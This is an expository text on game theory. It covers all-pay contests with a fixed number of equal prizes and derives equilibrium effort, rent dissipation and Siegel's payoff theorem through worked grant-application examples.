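# All-pay contests with a fixed number of winners: equilibrium effort and thresholds

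## The game: contestants, valuations and a fixed number of prizes

In an all-pay contest, everyone spends time, money or effort competing, but only some people win. Researchers write grant applications, firms lobby for a licence, and students compete in an exam for a limited number of places, and the losers do not get their time or money back. Economists study these contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, mostly to find out how much effort contestants make. Depending on what contestants know about each other and how many of them there are, effort may rise smoothly with the value a person puts on winning, be deliberately random, or jump from nothing to a fixed amount at some cutoff.

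Suppose ten researchers apply for three equal grants. Each decides how many hours to put into a proposal without seeing what the others decide. A panel ranks the proposals, funds the top three and draws lots if there is a tie for third place. The researchers use up their hours whether or not they win. In general there are n contestants and k equal prizes, with k smaller than n, and the share of winners is p = k/n, here 0.3. For now, assume that an hour of work adds the same quality to anyone's proposal and that the panel never makes a mistake.

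An applicant's valuation, v, is the largest number of hours that the applicant would give up for a grant that was certain to come. If e is the effort, the payoff is

v − e for a winner, and −e for a loser.

A contestant who values a grant at 100 hours of work and puts in 40 ends up 60 hours ahead with a grant and 40 behind without one. The average payoff is P·v − e, where P is the chance of winning, v the valuation and e the effort, so working 40 hours is worthwhile only if the chance of a grant is at least 40 per cent. This assumes that contestants are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. People who dislike risk put in less effort. Hillman and Samet (1987) proved this in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* for contestants who compete for one prize that they all value equally.

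Losers pay in this game, unlike in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. The general definition in *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) also covers contests in which some costs fall only on winners, as long as losers pay some part of what they bid.

Equal prizes keep the game simple because each contestant considers only the difference between winning a prize and getting nothing. With unequal prizes there are several such differences, and the organiser has to decide how to split the money. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) traces this problem to Francis Galton, who asked in 1902 how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize and proposed a ratio of three to one.

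### What contestants know about each other

Contestants value a prize differently. A grant may decide whether one applicant stays in research but be a minor convenience to another. In a small field, the ten applicants may know each other's valuations, and then valuations are commonly known. In a national call, they probably don't. The usual model of that situation has private valuations, meaning that each contestant knows only their own valuation v and the distribution F from which every valuation is independently drawn. F(v) is the share of the population with a valuation of v or less.

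Much of what follows from private valuations rests on one number, the win probability H(v). This is the chance that a contestant with valuation v is among the k highest valuations, or in other words that at most k − 1 of the n − 1 rivals have a higher one:

H(v) = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n − 1, j) · (1 − F(v))^j · F(v)^(n − 1 − j),

where C(n − 1, j) counts the ways of choosing j rivals out of n − 1. For the ten applicants and three grants, H is 9 per cent for somebody exactly in the middle of the distribution. It is 46 per cent for somebody who values a grant more than 70 per cent of the population does, and 95 per cent at the ninetieth percentile. H is a chance of ranking high in valuation. It becomes the chance of actually winning only if contestants with higher valuations always make more effort.

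### Equilibrium, and why effort may be random

A strategy is a contestant's plan for choosing effort. When valuations are private, it gives an effort for every valuation the contestant might have. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each contestant, such that no contestant gains by changing only their own.

Such a set can be hard to find. Suppose that ten applicants all value a grant at 100 hours, and all know this. If everyone works for 30 hours, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning and an average payoff of zero. Anyone who works for 31 hours instead wins for certain and comes out 69 hours ahead, so the common effort of 30 hours cannot last. Higher common efforts cannot last either, even at 100 hours, where each applicant loses 70 hours on average and would do better to stay out. Unequal efforts are also unstable. If three applicants work more than the rest, they gain by cutting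 their hours until they are barely ahead, and any of the other seven who are working gain by stopping. But once the leaders have cut their effort to almost zero, an idle applicant can overtake them with very little work.

Hillman and Samet, who made this argument for a single prize, showed that an equilibrium still exists in mixed strategies, where contestants pick their effort at random from a range, with set probabilities. The simplest case has two contestants and one prize that both value at V. In equilibrium, each picks an effort between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. An effort of x beats the rival with probability x/V, so it brings in (x/V)·V = x on average. Subtracting the effort x leaves an expected payoff of zero for every effort in the range, and no contestant can do better by deviating.

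Private valuations can make it unnecessary for contestants to randomise their effort. If valuations vary continuously, two contestants almost never have the same one, so each can follow a fixed rule that turns valuation into effort and still be unpredictable to rivals who cannot see the valuation. With only a few possible valuations, contestants can share the same one, and those who do have to randomise again. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) solves the game for a finite set of types.

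### Turning ability into valuation

Applicants also differ in how well they write proposals, which looks like a second complication on top of valuations. Mostly it isn't one.

Measure effort by the quality of the proposal, in points. Suppose that a grant is worth w hours to an applicant who needs c hours to produce each point, so that a low c means high ability. A proposal of quality x then costs c·x hours, and if P(x) is the chance that it wins, the applicant chooses x to make

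P(x)·w − c·x

as large as possible. Dividing the whole expression by c gives P(x)·(w/c) − x. Since c is a positive number, the x that was best before is still best. The applicant therefore behaves exactly like someone who needs one unit of effort per point and has a valuation of w/c. If a grant is worth 120 hours to two applicants, one of whom needs two hours per point and the other three, their valuations are 60 and 40 points. A third applicant, who needs two hours per point but would give only 80 hours for a grant, also has a valuation of 40 points and makes the same choices as the second.

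Moldovanu and Sela modelled contestants with privately known ability and noted that the model has the same structure as an auction with private valuations. In *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Yoon (2014) let contestants differ in both valuation and ability, and combined these two pieces of private information into a single ratio. F is then the distribution of that ratio.

The division still works if each extra point of quality is harder to produce than the last, as long as each contestant's cost is their own c times the same function of x. Effort can then be measured in units of that function. The method fails when contestants' cost curves cross. In Siegel's example, three firms lobby for one monopoly. Two have good lobbyists, and the third has an established reputation that makes a little influence very cheap and a lot very expensive. No change of units turns that difference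 into a difference in valuation. Siegel can still rank the firms by their reach, the most influence each could buy without making a loss if it were certain to win, but two firms with the same reach may face quite different costs at lower levels of influence. The division also relies on risk neutrality, and it leaves each contestant's payoff in that contestant's own units, so adding up the contestants' total cost requires converting back into hours.

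### Two rules for choosing the winners

So far the panel has ranked proposals perfectly, but real panels do not. A model must therefore specify precisely how much effort counts. It does this with a contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón, presents this function as the main tool of the subject, applicable to wars and patent races as well as sport. According to Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, it also distinguishes the standard models from one another. Two of those models matter most here.

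In the all-pay auction, the k contestants with the highest efforts are certain to win, a lottery settles ties, and everyone pays for their effort. One extra minute of work can therefore win a whole grant, which is why no fixed level of effort worked in the example above. The model took shape in the 1980s in work on lobbying and on research races between firms. Hillman and Samet published their analysis in 1987. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989), Hillman and Riley let contestants value the prize differently and found that those with low valuations are discouraged from taking part. Beviá and Corchón, in *Contests*, credit the all-pay auction to the 1989 paper, but Hillman and Samet cite a 1978 working paper by Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley that already had the equilibrium for two contestants.

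In the Tullock contest, more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning but does not guarantee a prize. In its simplest form, with one prize, a contestant who supplies 40 of the 200 hours that all contestants work has a 20 per cent chance, as if each hour were a lottery ticket. An exponent r sets how strongly effort affects the outcome, so the same lead in hours counts for more when r is higher. If r is infinite, the highest effort always wins and the Tullock contest becomes the all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, give two reasons why the highest bidder for a political favour might lose: the politician has other things to consider, or cannot tell the bids apart exactly. Both reasons also apply to a grant panel. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical foundations of contest success functions into four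 kinds, and one can derive Tullock's form from any of them.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed this contest in 1980, in a paper on rent seeking. A rent is income from a privilege such as a monopoly or an import quota, and rent seeking is spending to capture it. Other writers had largely assumed that rivals would together spend as much as the privilege was worth. Economists call the part of the prizes' value that contestants use up in effort rent dissipation, so these writers were assuming complete dissipation. Tullock (2008), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a reprint of the 1980 paper, objected that dissipation need not be complete, because the average cost of trying to win differs from the cost of trying a little harder. In Hillman and Samet's all-pay auction, by contrast, dissipation is complete on average for any number of contestants from two upwards, provided their valuations are equal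 and commonly known. The results differ because the two models use different success functions.

Kirkegaard notes that private information is hard to handle under Tullock's rule, even when each contestant has only one hidden characteristic. Most of the theory of private valuations therefore uses the all-pay auction.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

The literature on contests uses the word "threshold" for at least four different things.

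- When valuations are commonly known, Siegel's threshold is the most that the marginal contestant, the one with the (k+1)-th highest valuation, could spend on a certain prize without losing by it. If the ten applicants have valuations of 100, 90, 80, 70 and so on down, the marginal contestant is the fourth and the threshold is 70 hours. This is a level of effort, and contestants may well choose efforts below it.
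- In a very large contest, the threshold is a valuation. With 10,000 applicants and 3,000 grants, it is the valuation that 30 per cent of applicants exceed. Those below it make practically no effort, and nearly all of those above it make about the same effort. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, developed a method for contests of this kind, with many contestants who may have private information.
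- A rule can create a cutoff. If the application form alone takes 50 hours, nobody with a valuation below 50 will apply. The actual cutoff is higher still, since an applicant who values a grant at exactly 50 hours would break even only if certain to win. Moldovanu and Sela discuss entry fees and minimum bids as ways of keeping out contestants of low ability.
- In a noisy contest, where luck affects how good a proposal turns out to be, the threshold is the quality that a proposal has to reach to be funded. It is a bar for performance, and the same effort may clear it one year and miss it the next.

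A threshold strategy, which means no effort below a cutoff valuation and one fixed effort above it, arises in large contests and under certain rules. With few contestants, private valuations and freely variable effort, the equilibrium is not a threshold. Suppose that, among the ten applicants, everyone in the top 30 per cent of valuations worked the same number of hours and the rest did nothing. More than half the time, at least three of an active applicant's nine rivals would also be active, and the panel would have to draw lots. An active applicant would win a grant with a probability of about 81 per cent. One extra minute of work would raise that to 100 per cent, a gain worth about 15 hours to somebody with a valuation of 80 hours. Everyone above the cutoff has the same reason to add the minute, so the common effort is not an equilibrium. In the all-pay auction, equilibrium effort instead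 rises smoothly from zero with valuation.

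## Equilibrium effort when valuations are private

Valuations are again private and lie between zero and some maximum. Their distribution F is smooth, with density f. In a symmetric equilibrium, every contestant with valuation v exerts the same effort b(v).

### Why effort rises with valuation

In equilibrium, an applicant's chance of winning never falls as their valuation rises. Suppose instead that an applicant who values a grant at 40 hours chose an effort with a better chance of winning than the effort chosen by an applicant who values it at 60. Call the extra chance d and the extra hours c. The 40-hour applicant chose the extra chance, so 40·d is at least c. The 60-hour applicant passed it up, so 60·d is at most c. These cannot both be true if d is positive. Effort never falls as valuation rises either, because anyone who worked longer than somebody else for the same chance would cut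 back. Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on games with private information, proves the result about chances for a very wide class of games, including ones with many rounds and ones in which losers pay nothing.

So far the rule could have flat stretches, where people with different valuations work equally long. The argument from the previous section rules out every such stretch, including one at zero hours, because an applicant in it would gain by working an extra minute to beat the others. Hartline uses the same argument for the first-price auction, where only the winner pays. It is stronger here because an applicant who has already spent the hours strictly prefers winning to losing at any positive valuation.

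Effort also cannot jump as valuation rises. If nobody ever worked between 20 and 25 hours, an applicant who worked 25 could work just over 20 instead and beat the same people. A contestant with a valuation of zero makes no effort. Effort therefore starts at zero and rises continuously and strictly with valuation, so the contestants with the k highest valuations win, and a contestant with valuation v wins with probability H(v).

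### The equilibrium formula

A contestant wins by beating the k-th strongest of the n − 1 rivals, who can be called the critical rival. With ten applicants and three grants, this is the third strongest of the other nine. H(v), which the previous section wrote as a binomial sum, is the chance that the critical rival's valuation is below v. Its derivative is therefore the density of the critical rival's valuation. When the sum is differentiated, all but one of the terms cancel:

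H′(v) = (n − 1) · C(n − 2, k − 1) · (1 − F(v))^(k − 1) · F(v)^(n − k − 1) · f(v).

Every effort between zero and the highest one belongs to some valuation, so any deviation within that range amounts to copying the effort of somebody with a different valuation z. A contestant who does this has an average payoff of

v·H(z) − b(z).

In equilibrium the best valuation to copy is one's own. The derivative with respect to z must therefore be zero at z = v, which gives

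b′(v) = v·H′(v).

The left side is the extra effort needed to move up slightly in the ranking. The right side is the chance of overtaking the critical rival by doing so, times the value of a prize. Adding up from zero, where effort is zero, and integrating by parts gives the equilibrium effort:

b(v) = ∫₀ᵛ z·H′(z) dz = v·H(v) − ∫₀ᵛ H(z) dz.

A zero derivative could also mark a minimum, so the second step is to check that z = v gives the highest payoff. With the solution substituted in, the payoff from copying z has derivative (v − z)·H′(z), which is positive for every z below v and negative for every z above it. The payoff is therefore higher at z = v than at any other effort in the range. Efforts above the range are worse, because the highest effort in the range already wins for certain. Moldovanu and Sela do an equivalent check for contests with several prizes that may be unequal.

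They also state that this is the only symmetric equilibrium. In 2000 they conjectured that no equilibrium existed in which identical contestants follow different rules, but proofs were available only for two contestants. *Simple vs Optimal Mechanisms in Auctions with Convex Payments* (2017) cites Chawla and Hartline's 2013 result that the strictly increasing symmetric equilibrium is the only equilibrium when winning depends only on how efforts rank. Contest rules that depend on the absolute level of effort tend to have several equilibria.

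### What a contestant keeps

A contestant's chance of a prize is worth v·H(v). Effort is v·H(v) minus the integral of H, so the integral is the contestant's expected payoff.

Contestants keep this much because nobody else can see their valuation. An applicant who values a grant at 60 hours could work the same hours as one who values it at 59 and have the same chance of winning, but would get one more hour of value from each grant won. The 60-hour applicant must therefore be better off than the 59-hour one by about one hour times the chance of winning. Adding up these steps from zero gives the integral of H, which economists call an information rent.

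### Three contestants and two prizes

Let three applicants compete for two grants, and measure hours in hundreds, so that valuations lie between 0 and 1. Suppose all valuations in that range are equally likely, which makes F(v) = v. A contestant fails only if both rivals have higher valuations, which happens with probability (1 − v)². Hence

H(v) = 1 − (1 − v)² = 2v − v²,

and H′(v) = 2 − 2v. The first-order condition is b′(v) = 2v − 2v², and so

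b(v) = v² − (2/3)v³.

| Valuation | Chance of winning | Effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.281 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The highest effort is 1/3, or 33 hours and 20 minutes, from a contestant who values a grant at 100 hours. Effort rises fastest at a valuation of 0.5 and levels off near 0 and 1. At low valuations, overtaking a rival brings little because the prize is worth little to the contestant. At high valuations, extra effort rarely makes the difference, because the critical rival is the weaker of the two and seldom has a valuation close to 1.

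The equilibrium can be checked by hand for one valuation. An applicant at 0.5 who follows the rule puts in 0.167, wins three times in four, and has an average payoff of 0.375 − 0.167 = 0.208. Here is what some other efforts would bring:

- Copying a valuation of 0.4 costs 0.117 and wins with probability 0.64, for a payoff of 0.203.
- Copying a valuation of 0.6 costs 0.216 and wins with probability 0.84, for a payoff of 0.204.
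- The highest effort, 0.333, wins for certain and leaves 0.167.
- Doing nothing leaves zero.

The losses from small mistakes are tiny, at about half an hour of work for a deviation of five hours.

In the same calculation for ten applicants and three grants, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours, effort rises much more steeply in the middle of the range. An applicant with a valuation of 50 hours works for about 4 hours, one at 70 works for 27, and one at 90 works for 65. Nobody works for more than 70 hours. As the numbers of contestants and prizes grow in proportion, the rise in effort approaches a step.

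### Total effort and revenue equivalence

The revenue equivalence theorem gives a shortcut for calculating expected total effort. Hartline shows that, when valuations are independent, a contestant's expected payment (here, effort) depends only on how the chance of winning varies with valuation and on what a contestant with a valuation of zero pays. Two games that agree on both have the same expected total payment, so the total for a hard game can be calculated from an easier one.

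The easy game here is an auction in which the k highest bidders each receive a prize and pay the highest losing bid, while losers pay nothing. Bidding one's true valuation is best whatever the others do, because a winner's own bid does not affect the price. The k highest valuations therefore win, as in the all-pay contest, and somebody with a valuation of zero pays nothing. Each of the k winners pays the (k+1)-th highest valuation, so in both games

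expected total effort = k × the expected (k+1)-th highest valuation.

With three contestants and two prizes, the third highest valuation is the lowest of three draws between 0 and 1, which averages 1/4, so expected total effort is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Calculating it directly gives the same result, because each contestant's effort, v² − (2/3)v³, averages 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, or 1/2 for all three. The two winners' valuations add up to 5/4 on average, so the contestants use up 40 per cent of the value of the prizes. In the contest with ten applicants, the fourth highest valuation averages 63.6 hours, expected total effort is 191 hours, and rent dissipation is 78 per cent.

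The shortcut also gives a single contestant's effort, which is the chance of winning times the average valuation of the critical rival, given that the contestant wins. In the small contest, a contestant with a valuation of 0.5 would win the auction three times in four and pay 2/9 on average after winning, because that is the critical rival's expected valuation when it is below 0.5. The contestant's effort is therefore 3/4 × 2/9 = 1/6, as in the table. Hartline uses this method to solve the one-prize contest between two contestants with valuations between 0 and 1, where effort is v²/2.

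The auction and the contest are equal only on average. In the auction the losers pay nothing and the winners pay more, whereas in the contest all three applicants spend their hours.

### Effort that gets harder, and contestants who dislike risk

The formula also applies when each extra point of quality is harder to produce than the last. If a proposal of quality x takes γ(x) hours, the formula gives the hours, and quality is the x that those hours produce. Moldovanu and Sela prove this for convex γ and also for concave γ, where each extra point is easier. The winners and the hours worked are the same as when quality is proportional to hours, but the differences in quality change. If γ(x) = x² in the contest with three applicants, the strongest possible applicant reaches a quality of 0.58, and an applicant with half that valuation works half as long and reaches 0.41, which is only 29 per cent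 lower. Revenue equivalence then applies to total hours and not to total quality, which is one reason why several prizes can be better than one for an organiser who wants quality.

When valuations are equal and commonly known, risk aversion lowers effort, as Hillman and Samet proved. When valuations are private, Fibich, Gavious and Sela found in *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players* that risk aversion makes contestants with low valuations work less and those with high valuations work more. A contestant with a low valuation will probably lose, so extra effort mostly makes the likely loss bigger. For a contestant with a high valuation, who will probably win, extra effort reduces the risk of spending many hours and getting nothing.

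Klose and Schweinzer (2019) found the same pattern for contestants who dislike variance in their payoffs, with any number of contestants and general distributions of valuations. They also found that a variance-averse contestant facing a single risk-neutral opponent, with uniformly distributed valuations, works more than the opponent would at the same valuation, even when that valuation is low. Effort therefore depends on the opponent's attitude to risk as well as one's own, and cautious people do not always hold back in contests.

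### Budget limits

Some applicants value a grant highly but have only two free weekends. This time budget is a second piece of private information, so valuation alone no longer determines rank. An applicant with a high valuation can lose to a rival who values the grant less but has more time.

Kotowski and Li (2013), in *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints*, study contests for one prize in which each contestant has a private spending limit that is independent of how much they value the prize. They look for equilibria in which a contestant spends b(v) if the budget allows it and the whole budget if not. For two contestants with independent private valuations, their condition for b becomes

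b′(v) = v·f(v)·(1 − G(b)) / (1 − v·(1 − F(v))·g(b)),

where G is the distribution of budgets, g is its density, and both are taken at the effort b(v). Without budget limits the right side would be just v·f(v). The factor 1 − G(b) lowers effort, because a rival with a slightly higher valuation may be out of money already and need no overtaking. The denominator raises it, because a little more effort now also beats keen rivals who are stuck at their limit.

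Suppose valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and budgets between 1/8 and 9/8. Up to a valuation of 0.5, effort is still v²/2 because it does not exceed the smallest budget. The slope of the effort curve then jumps from 0.5 to 0.67. With a large enough budget, a contestant with a valuation of 0.75 spends 0.308, compared with 0.281 without budget limits, while one with a valuation of 1 spends 0.485, compared with 0.5. Kotowski and Li find more generally that budget limits make well-funded contestants with middling valuations more aggressive.

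If budgets are close together, the density g is large and the denominator can reach zero, in which case no smooth rule is possible. Changing only the number of contestants can also determine whether a continuous equilibrium of this kind exists.

### Correlated valuations

The assumption that valuations are independent is harder to drop. An applicant who thinks highly of a grant scheme may have reason to think that others do too, for instance because its grants have recently helped several careers in the field. The applicant's valuation is then informative about the rivals' valuations. As Hartline points out, an applicant who exerts the effort of someone with a different valuation no longer has that person's probability of winning, because the two hold different beliefs about the competition.

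Let h(z | v) be the density of the critical rival's valuation at z, as estimated by a contestant with valuation v. Overtaking rivals around z is worth v·h(z | v) to that contestant. If valuations are independent, h does not depend on v, so a higher valuation always increases the gain from extra effort. If valuations are correlated, a higher valuation makes the prize more valuable but may also make it less likely that the critical rival's valuation is near z. For example, going from a valuation of 50 to one of 60 raises the value of the prize by a fifth. If it also cuts the density at z by more than a sixth, the gain from extra effort falls, and effort need not rise with valuation.

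Mild correlation between valuations does not stop effort from rising with valuation. Kotowski and Li give the example of two contestants whose signals of value have the joint density (4/5)(1 + v₁v₂). If the signals are the valuations themselves, v·h(z | v) rises with v everywhere, and effort still rises with valuation. Under perfect correlation, this equilibrium no longer exists. Each contestant can work out everyone's valuation from their own, so valuations are in effect commonly known and contestants have to choose their effort at random.

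Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, found sufficient but fairly restrictive conditions for a symmetric equilibrium in which effort rises with a contestant's signal when signals are affiliated, a strong form of positive correlation. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, also require the equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the other players, which excludes some unreasonable strategies. They prove that such equilibria exist in a class of auctions that includes all-pay auctions with affiliated types. The main condition in their general theory is "increasing differences", which means that when rivals' effort rises with their types, the gain from a given increase in one's own effort grows with one's own type. This is the same as the requirement on v·h(z | v).

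### Contestants drawn from different distributions

The derivation also assumed that all valuations are drawn from the same distribution F. In practice, everyone may know that one applicant has a famous laboratory and another is just starting out, without knowing exactly how much either wants the grant.

For two contestants and one prize, Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, proved that each contest in a certain class has a unique equilibrium, and gave the solution as a differential equation. Ding (2026), in *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, gives the efforts directly as integrals of the two contestants' type distributions, which may be continuous, discrete or a mixture.

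Ding describes a contestant by percentile instead of valuation. Let Q₁(p) be the valuation of contestant 1 at percentile p, and Q₂ the same for contestant 2. Suppose that contestant 1 at percentile p makes the same effort as contestant 2 at percentile φ(p). Contestant 1 then wins with probability φ(p), and contestant 2, at that effort, wins with probability p. Each pushes effort to the point where a little more of it costs as much as the added chance is worth. If e(p) is the shared effort, this gives e′(p) = Q₁(p)·φ′(p) for contestant 1 and e′(p) = Q₂(φ(p)) for contestant 2. Setting the two equal and adding up from the top, where both are at their highest percentile, leads to

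∫ from φ(p) to 1 of dt/Q₂(t) = ∫ from p to 1 of dt/Q₁(t).

This equation determines φ, and integrating Q₂(φ(p)) then gives the efforts. If the two distributions are the same, φ(p) = p and the result reduces to the earlier formula.

In one of Ding's examples, contestant 2 values the prize at 2, and contestant 1's valuation v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Contestant 1 exerts no effort when v is below 0.61. Above that cutoff, contestant 1's effort is 2(v − 0.61), which rises from 0 to 0.79. This is not a threshold strategy, because effort above the cutoff varies with v. Contestant 2, whose valuation everybody knows, has to randomise effort between 0 and 0.79.

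Now suppose contestant 1's valuation is 1 for certain. Contestant 2 responds by working harder, so contestant 1's average payoff drops to zero, even though contestant 1's valuation is never lower than before. Previously, contestant 1 earned 0.21 when the valuation was 1.

When valuations come from different distributions, the contestant with the higher valuation may also lose. In Ding's example, contestant 1's valuation is again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while contestant 2's is 1 with probability one half and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A contestant 1 with a valuation of 0.45 makes an effort of 0.083 and beats a contestant 2 with a valuation of 0.5, who makes an effort of 0.071. Ding proves that the higher valuation always wins only if the two distributions are identical. The formula for total effort therefore no longer holds when they differ, since it depends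 on the highest valuations winning. If two contestants start out identical, making one weaker always lowers expected total effort, while making one stronger can raise or lower it, because the prize is worth more to that contestant but the contest is less even.

When three or more contestants differ from one another, they can behave in ways that identical contestants do not. Parreiras and Rubinchik, in *Contests with three or more heterogeneous agents*, found that a contestant may make no effort at any valuation, or may switch abruptly between no effort and a lot of it. In *Ex ante heterogeneity in all-pay many-player auctions with Pareto distribution of costs*, they solve a case in which each contestant's cost of effort is drawn from a Pareto distribution with its own lower bound. The equilibrium is unique, and contestants with a relatively high lower bound never take part, even when their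 actual cost turns out to be small.

### Recovering valuations from efforts

Researchers cannot observe valuations directly, but they often have records of effort, such as hours, spending or scores. They can estimate valuations from these records by inverting the equilibrium formula.

The first-order condition gives v = b′(v)/H′(v), which still contains the unknown rule b and the unknown distribution F. Because effort rises with valuation, however, a contestant at the 80th percentile of valuation is also at the 80th percentile of effort. Let G now be the distribution of observed efforts and g its density. Then F(v) can be replaced by G(e), and f(v)/b′(v) by g(e), and everything unknown drops out:

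v = 1 / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, k − 1) · (1 − G(e))^(k − 1) · G(e)^(n − k − 1) · g(e)].

The expression in the square brackets is the increase in the chance of winning per unit of extra effort. Each contestant chooses the effort at which this increase times their valuation equals one, so their valuation is the reciprocal of the increase. In the contest with three applicants and two grants, half of all efforts are below 1/6, and the density of efforts at 1/6 is 2. The formula gives 1/(2 · 0.5 · 2) = 0.5, which is the valuation of an applicant whose effort is 1/6.

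The method can also show that the model is wrong. The estimated valuation must rise with effort, so if it falls anywhere, the data cannot come from this equilibrium. Estimates are least reliable where effort rises slowly with valuation, because a small error in measured effort then causes a large error in the estimated valuation. This affects low valuations most when there are few prizes, and high valuations most when there are nearly as many prizes as contestants.

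Risk aversion is a more serious difficulty because two groups that differ in both valuations and risk aversion can produce exactly the same distribution of efforts. Estimating both therefore requires further information, such as the range of valuations.

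## Equilibrium effort when valuations are known to all

When contestants know each other's valuations, none can profit from private information, so the information rent from the previous section disappears. A contestant can still expect a positive payoff, but only if they value a prize more than the marginal contestant does.

Suppose that applicants A, B and C compete for two grants. They value a grant at 10, 8 and 5 days of work, and all three know these values. As with the ten applicants in the first section, no set of fixed efforts is stable, because the winners would cut their work until the loser could easily overtake one of them. The applicants therefore choose their effort at random.

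### Identical contestants

The random efforts that replace fixed ones are easiest to derive when A, B and C all value a grant at the same number of days, V. Let each of them pick an effort at random from the same distribution, and let G(x) be the chance that the effort is x or less. An applicant who works for x days fails only if both rivals work longer, which happens with probability (1 − G(x))². The average payoff from x days of work is therefore

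V·[1 − (1 − G(x))²] − x.

Applicants pick at random only among efforts that are equally good, so this payoff must be the same for every effort in the range. The lowest effort in the range shows what it is. Somebody who works that little almost always loses to both rivals, so the lowest effort must be zero and the payoff must be zero as well. This gives (1 − G(x))² = 1 − x/V, and so

G(x) = 1 − √(1 − x/V), for x between 0 and V.

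An effort of V wins for certain and breaks even, and anything higher makes a loss, so nobody gains by leaving the range. If V is 10 days, half of all efforts are above 7.5 days and almost a third are above 9. Efforts bunch near the top because an extra hour there matters only if both rivals are also working very hard, so it is worthwhile only if rivals' efforts are densely packed at that level.

Each contestant's average effort is the area under 1 − G(x), which is (2/3)·V. Three contestants therefore spend 2V on average, the full value of the two prizes. When valuations were private and uniformly distributed from zero upwards, they spent only 40 per cent of that value. A contestant can produce the distribution G by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and working for V·(1 − u²) days. In a given contest, total effort therefore exceeds the value of the prizes whenever the three contestants'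 values of u² add up to less than 1, which happens with probability π/6, or about 52 per cent.

With k prizes and k + 1 identical contestants, the same steps give G(x) = 1 − (1 − x/V)^(1/k) and an average effort of k·V/(k + 1). Total effort is again k·V, the combined value of the prizes. Yasar Barut and Dan Kovenock analysed a more general version in 1998, in which valuations are equal but the prizes may differ.

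Few applicants decide at random how long to work, but their efforts can still follow the distribution G. Suppose that the three valuations are private again but all lie between 9.9 and 10.1 days. The formula in the previous section then gives an effort of almost 10·H(v), so an applicant at percentile q of the valuations works for about 10·(1 − (1 − q)²) days. The share of applicants who work for x days or less is therefore about 1 − √(1 − x/10), which is G(x). Rivals face almost the same spread of efforts as if everyone had randomised. John Harsanyi gave this justification of mixed strategies for games in general in 1973.

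### Siegel's payoff theorem

When contestants differ, their average payoffs are easier to find than their strategies. Siegel (2009, *Econometrica*) showed how to calculate the payoffs without solving for the equilibrium.

The calculation starts from each contestant's reach, introduced in the first section, which in the all-pay auction is the contestant's valuation. The threshold is the (k+1)-th highest reach. With two grants, this is C's reach of 5 days, so C is the marginal contestant. A contestant's power is the payoff from winning for certain with an effort equal to the threshold. A's power is 10 − 5 = 5 days, B's is 3 and C's is 0. A fourth applicant, D, who valued a grant at 4 days would have a power of −1.

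By Siegel's theorem, each contestant's average payoff in any equilibrium is their power or zero, whichever is larger. A, B, C and D therefore get 5, 3, 0 and 0.

The proof first sets a lower bound on the average payoffs of A and B. C never works for more than 5 days, because C would then make a loss even with a grant. A and B can therefore each be sure of a grant by working a minute more than 5 days, so in equilibrium A's average payoff is at least 5 and B's is at least 3.

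Next, C's payoff must be zero. In any group of k + 1 contestants, here A, B and C, there is a lowest effort that any of them uses. Whoever uses it loses to the other two, who take both grants, and so cannot have a positive payoff. (Ties need separate treatment, but a contestant who risked losing a grant in a tie would add a minute.) A and B have positive payoffs, so this contestant must be C.

Finally, A and B cannot get more than their power. If A never worked more than, say, 4.5 days, C could work slightly longer, beat A every time and gain almost half a day. Since C gains nothing in equilibrium, A must sometimes work about 5 days, which gives A a payoff of at most 10 − 5 = 5. Every effort A uses gives the same average payoff, so A's average payoff is at most 5. The same argument limits B to 3.

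The theorem needs two conditions. No other contestant may have a power of exactly zero, which in the all-pay auction means that nobody ties with the marginal contestant's valuation. The marginal contestant's cost must also keep rising up to the threshold. Siegel shows that the result can fail without this second condition, using a contest for one prize worth 1. A strong contestant's cost is 0.9 per point of quality, while a weaker contestant's cost reaches 1 at a quality of 0.2 and stays flat up to a quality of 1. The threshold is 1, so the strong contestant's power is 0.1. But the weaker contestant can at best break even at a quality of 0.2 and has no reason to go further. In one equilibrium neither contestant goes above 0.2, and the strong contestant's payoff is 0.82.

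### Valuations of 10, 8 and 5

With the payoffs known, the random efforts of A, B and C follow from the indifference conditions. Let S_A(x), S_B(x) and S_C(x) be the chances that A, B and C work for more than x days. Each applicant fails only if both others work longer, so if all three use efforts around x,

- 10·(1 − S_B·S_C) − x = 5 for A,
- 8·(1 − S_A·S_C) − x = 3 for B,
- 5·(1 − S_A·S_B) − x = 0 for C.

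Rearranging gives S_B·S_C = (5 − x)/10, S_A·S_C = (5 − x)/8 and S_A·S_B = (5 − x)/5. Multiplying the second product by the third and dividing by the first leaves S_A² = (5 − x)/4. The other two follow in the same way:

S_A = √(5 − x)/2, S_B = 2·√(5 − x)/5, S_C = √(5 − x)/4.

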